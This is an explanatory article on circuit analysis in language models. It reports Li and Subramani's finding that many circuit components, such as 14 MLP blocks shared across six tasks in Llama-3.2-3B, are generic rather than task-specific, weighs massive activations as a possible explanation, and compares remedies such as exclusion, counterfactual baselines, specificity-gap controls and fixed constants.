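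The team repeated the main experiment in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features. These were about as specific as neurons, with a gap of 28.3% of the model's normal accuracy compared with 29.7% for neurons, and only a tenth as many units were needed. A component can be generic even within a single task. In indirect object identification, ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each prompt's own top features made the correct name far less likely. The team concludes that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

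### Whether massive activations explain the shared components

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen are MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and three are attention heads. One of these heads, at the last position in the prompt, gives 76% of its attention to the BOS token and less than 10% to the body of the prompt. This head is an attention sink, which suggests that massive activations might explain why all 17 components appear in every circuit.

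Massive activations at the first token can't explain why the group ranks high. Both scoring methods use a counterfactual baseline here, so nothing at a shared BOS token adds to a component's score. Even without a BOS token, the two versions of a prompt begin with the same words in at least five of the six tasks, where the counterfactual changes only the numbers, one word of a logical expression, or the order of the answers. A massive activation at the first token therefore doesn't raise the score of the MLP block that creates it, and the block's rank must come from its output at later tokens.

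The same holds for the head with the attention sink. Its key and value at the BOS token are the same on both prompts, so its score must come from something that differs between them. The head might give the BOS token a different share of its attention, or it might collect different content from the other tokens. Li and Subramani measured its attention only from the last position, so it may also behave differently at other positions.

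Massive activations could matter more when the circuit is tested. Zeroing an MLP block removes everything it writes, including values that didn't add to its importance score. Llama-3.2-3B is one of the models that collapse without their massive activations. If the block that creates them is among the 14 shared blocks, zeroing any task's circuit would ruin every task. The Gemma models' circuits contain nearly all the blocks, so they almost certainly include the one that creates the massive activations. Damage to every task from removing that block could by itself bring the specificity gap close to zero.

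The mean-ablation results show that losing the massive activation isn't the main reason accuracy falls. Li and Subramani computed each component's mean separately at each token position, over the counterfactual prompts of the task they were testing. When all these prompts begin with the same token, the mean at that position is the component's usual value. Mean-ablating the block that writes the massive activation therefore leaves that activation unchanged, and the constant key that attracts attention stays in place. Yet the circuits were as necessary as before, the gap was still only 1.6 points, and the accuracy losses under the two kinds of ablation had a correlation of 0.97.

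Position-specific means preserve a massive activation less well when it occurs at a period or newline, because the position of these tokens varies from one science question to the next. This could cause some of the remaining damage on the ARC tasks, but it is a less likely cause on addition problems, which all follow one short template.

A constant therefore explains little of what these blocks have in common. Mean ablation removes their response to the text, and removing it from half of a model's MLP blocks would almost certainly harm everything the model does. Arora and colleagues, however, scored the 12 neurons they removed with a zero baseline, under which constants can rank high. Both groups are generic, but the explanation for one doesn't carry over to the other.

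The choice between neurons and blocks also determines whether a test affects the massive activation. A neuron that is huge at the first token and ordinary elsewhere gets little credit under a counterfactual baseline, so it is usually left out of a neuron circuit, and ablating that circuit doesn't remove the massive activation. Ablating a block includes that neuron along with the other 8,191 in the block.

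### A shared algorithm or a common need

Before this study, researchers had often concluded from overlap between circuits that a model applies one algorithm to several tasks. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* recounts, Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 Medium's circuits for indirect object identification and a task called Colored Objects share 78% of their attention heads. Other teams found overlapping circuits for related kinds of sequence continuation and for similar edits to strings of text.

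Li and Subramani object that a component can also be in two circuits because every task needs it. An overlap is weaker evidence of a shared algorithm when the component appears in most circuits. A component in 95% of circuits would be in both by chance about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95, assuming the tasks are independent), so finding it in both is at most 1.1 times as likely if the tasks share an algorithm as if they don't. A component in 10% of circuits would be in both by chance 1% of the time, so finding it in both could be up to 100 times as likely if the tasks share an algorithm.

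Merullo and colleagues' result holds up fairly well by this standard, because it concerns attention heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, only three of 672 heads are in all six circuits, compared with 14 of 28 blocks. If heads are as selective in GPT-2 Medium, an overlap of 78% is far more than we would expect just from heads that every task needs. But the models and methods differ. A direct test would measure how much of the same circuit GPT-2 Medium reuses for an unrelated task such as addition.

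Both interpretations can also be right about the same component. One of the three shared heads, in layer 15, gives most of its attention to the body of the prompt, with 34% going to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the truth values in Boolean expressions, and 47% to the names in indirect object identification. It might be collecting whichever tokens the answer depends on, a step that every task needs and that the model performs in much the same way each time. A head like this has a recognizable function, and its importance score is informative even though the head isn't specific to any of the tasks.

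Li and Subramani consider the possibility that reusable steps allow a model to handle new tasks, in which case the shared components would deserve study in their own right. So far, they have examined the three heads on 16 prompts per task and left the 14 blocks for later work.

### What each remedy hides

The simplest remedy is to leave generic components out. Arora and colleagues did so with 12 neurons and later with the BOS token, and Chen, Plaat and van Stein used only heads from layer 1 onwards when comparing their method with the known circuit. Exclusion makes a circuit easier to read but hides how much of the output the excluded parts account for. RelP scores add up to the output only if nothing is missing, so a circuit without the 12 neurons explains only part of it, and readers need to know the missing share to judge the rest. The choice of what to exclude also depends on the tasks,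 because a neuron that is active on every prompt in four datasets might be inactive in a fifth.

A counterfactual baseline removes constants without anyone having to decide which components are generic. It is probably the best available method for studying how a model chooses between "Anna" and "Tom". But it removes constants even when the model needs them, so the resulting circuit can look complete while relying on values that nobody has listed. And as the 17 components in Llama-3.2-3B show, the method doesn't remove generic components that vary with the text. Chen, Plaat and van Stein's control prompts partly address this second problem by comparing a component's credit with the task present and absent, because a step needed for every prompt gets credit in both cases.

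Cross-task controls such as the specificity gap deal with both kinds of generic component because they compare a task's circuit with circuits for other tasks, but the result depends on which other tasks are included. Suppose ARC Easy accuracy falls by 60 points when the team ablates the ARC Easy circuit, by 60 when they ablate the ARC Challenge circuit, and by 30 when they ablate the circuit for any of the four remaining tasks. The average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits is 36 points, so the gap is 24. Without ARC Challenge in the set, the gap would be 30. Such a control therefore counts against components that two tasks use for the same good reason, and it would penalize the kind of shared algorithm that Merullo and colleagues were looking for.

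The gap can also reach zero simply because accuracy has a floor. If ablating any of the six circuits leaves the model guessing on a task, all six ablations look equally harmful. Ablating a smaller circuit is less likely to do this, but most of the circuits of heads and blocks remained unspecific when Li and Subramani kept only the top 5%. With the top 1%, the addition circuit became specific in most models. A measure without a floor, such as the probability of the correct answer, could show differences that accuracy misses.

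Another option is to keep the constants and declare them a fixed part of the circuit. For LLaMA2-7B, a researcher would state that the circuit assumes average values at the first token of about 2,557 in dimension 2533 and −1,507 in dimension 1415, hold them there during every test, and rank only the remaining components. Li and Janson came close to this when they exempted the first position from ablation. The usual test of a circuit, which replaces everything outside it with counterfactual values, also leaves the constants in place, but only implicitly. Stating them would show readers that the circuit can't work without them. The researcher could then report performance with the constants in place and with them set to zero.

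Declaring a component fixed can hide variation that matters. In LLaMA2-7B, the position of the second pair of massive activations depends on where the first period or newline falls, so a list of fixed values at fixed positions would be wrong for many texts. Heads also differ in how much they attend to a constant key, and that amount can change with the task even when the key doesn't. A component declared constant should therefore pass a mean-ablation test on the prompts being studied, and the heads that respond to it should stay in the ranking. Blocks like the 14 in Llama-3.2-3B would fail this test, and it is more promising to find out which of their neurons each task uses.
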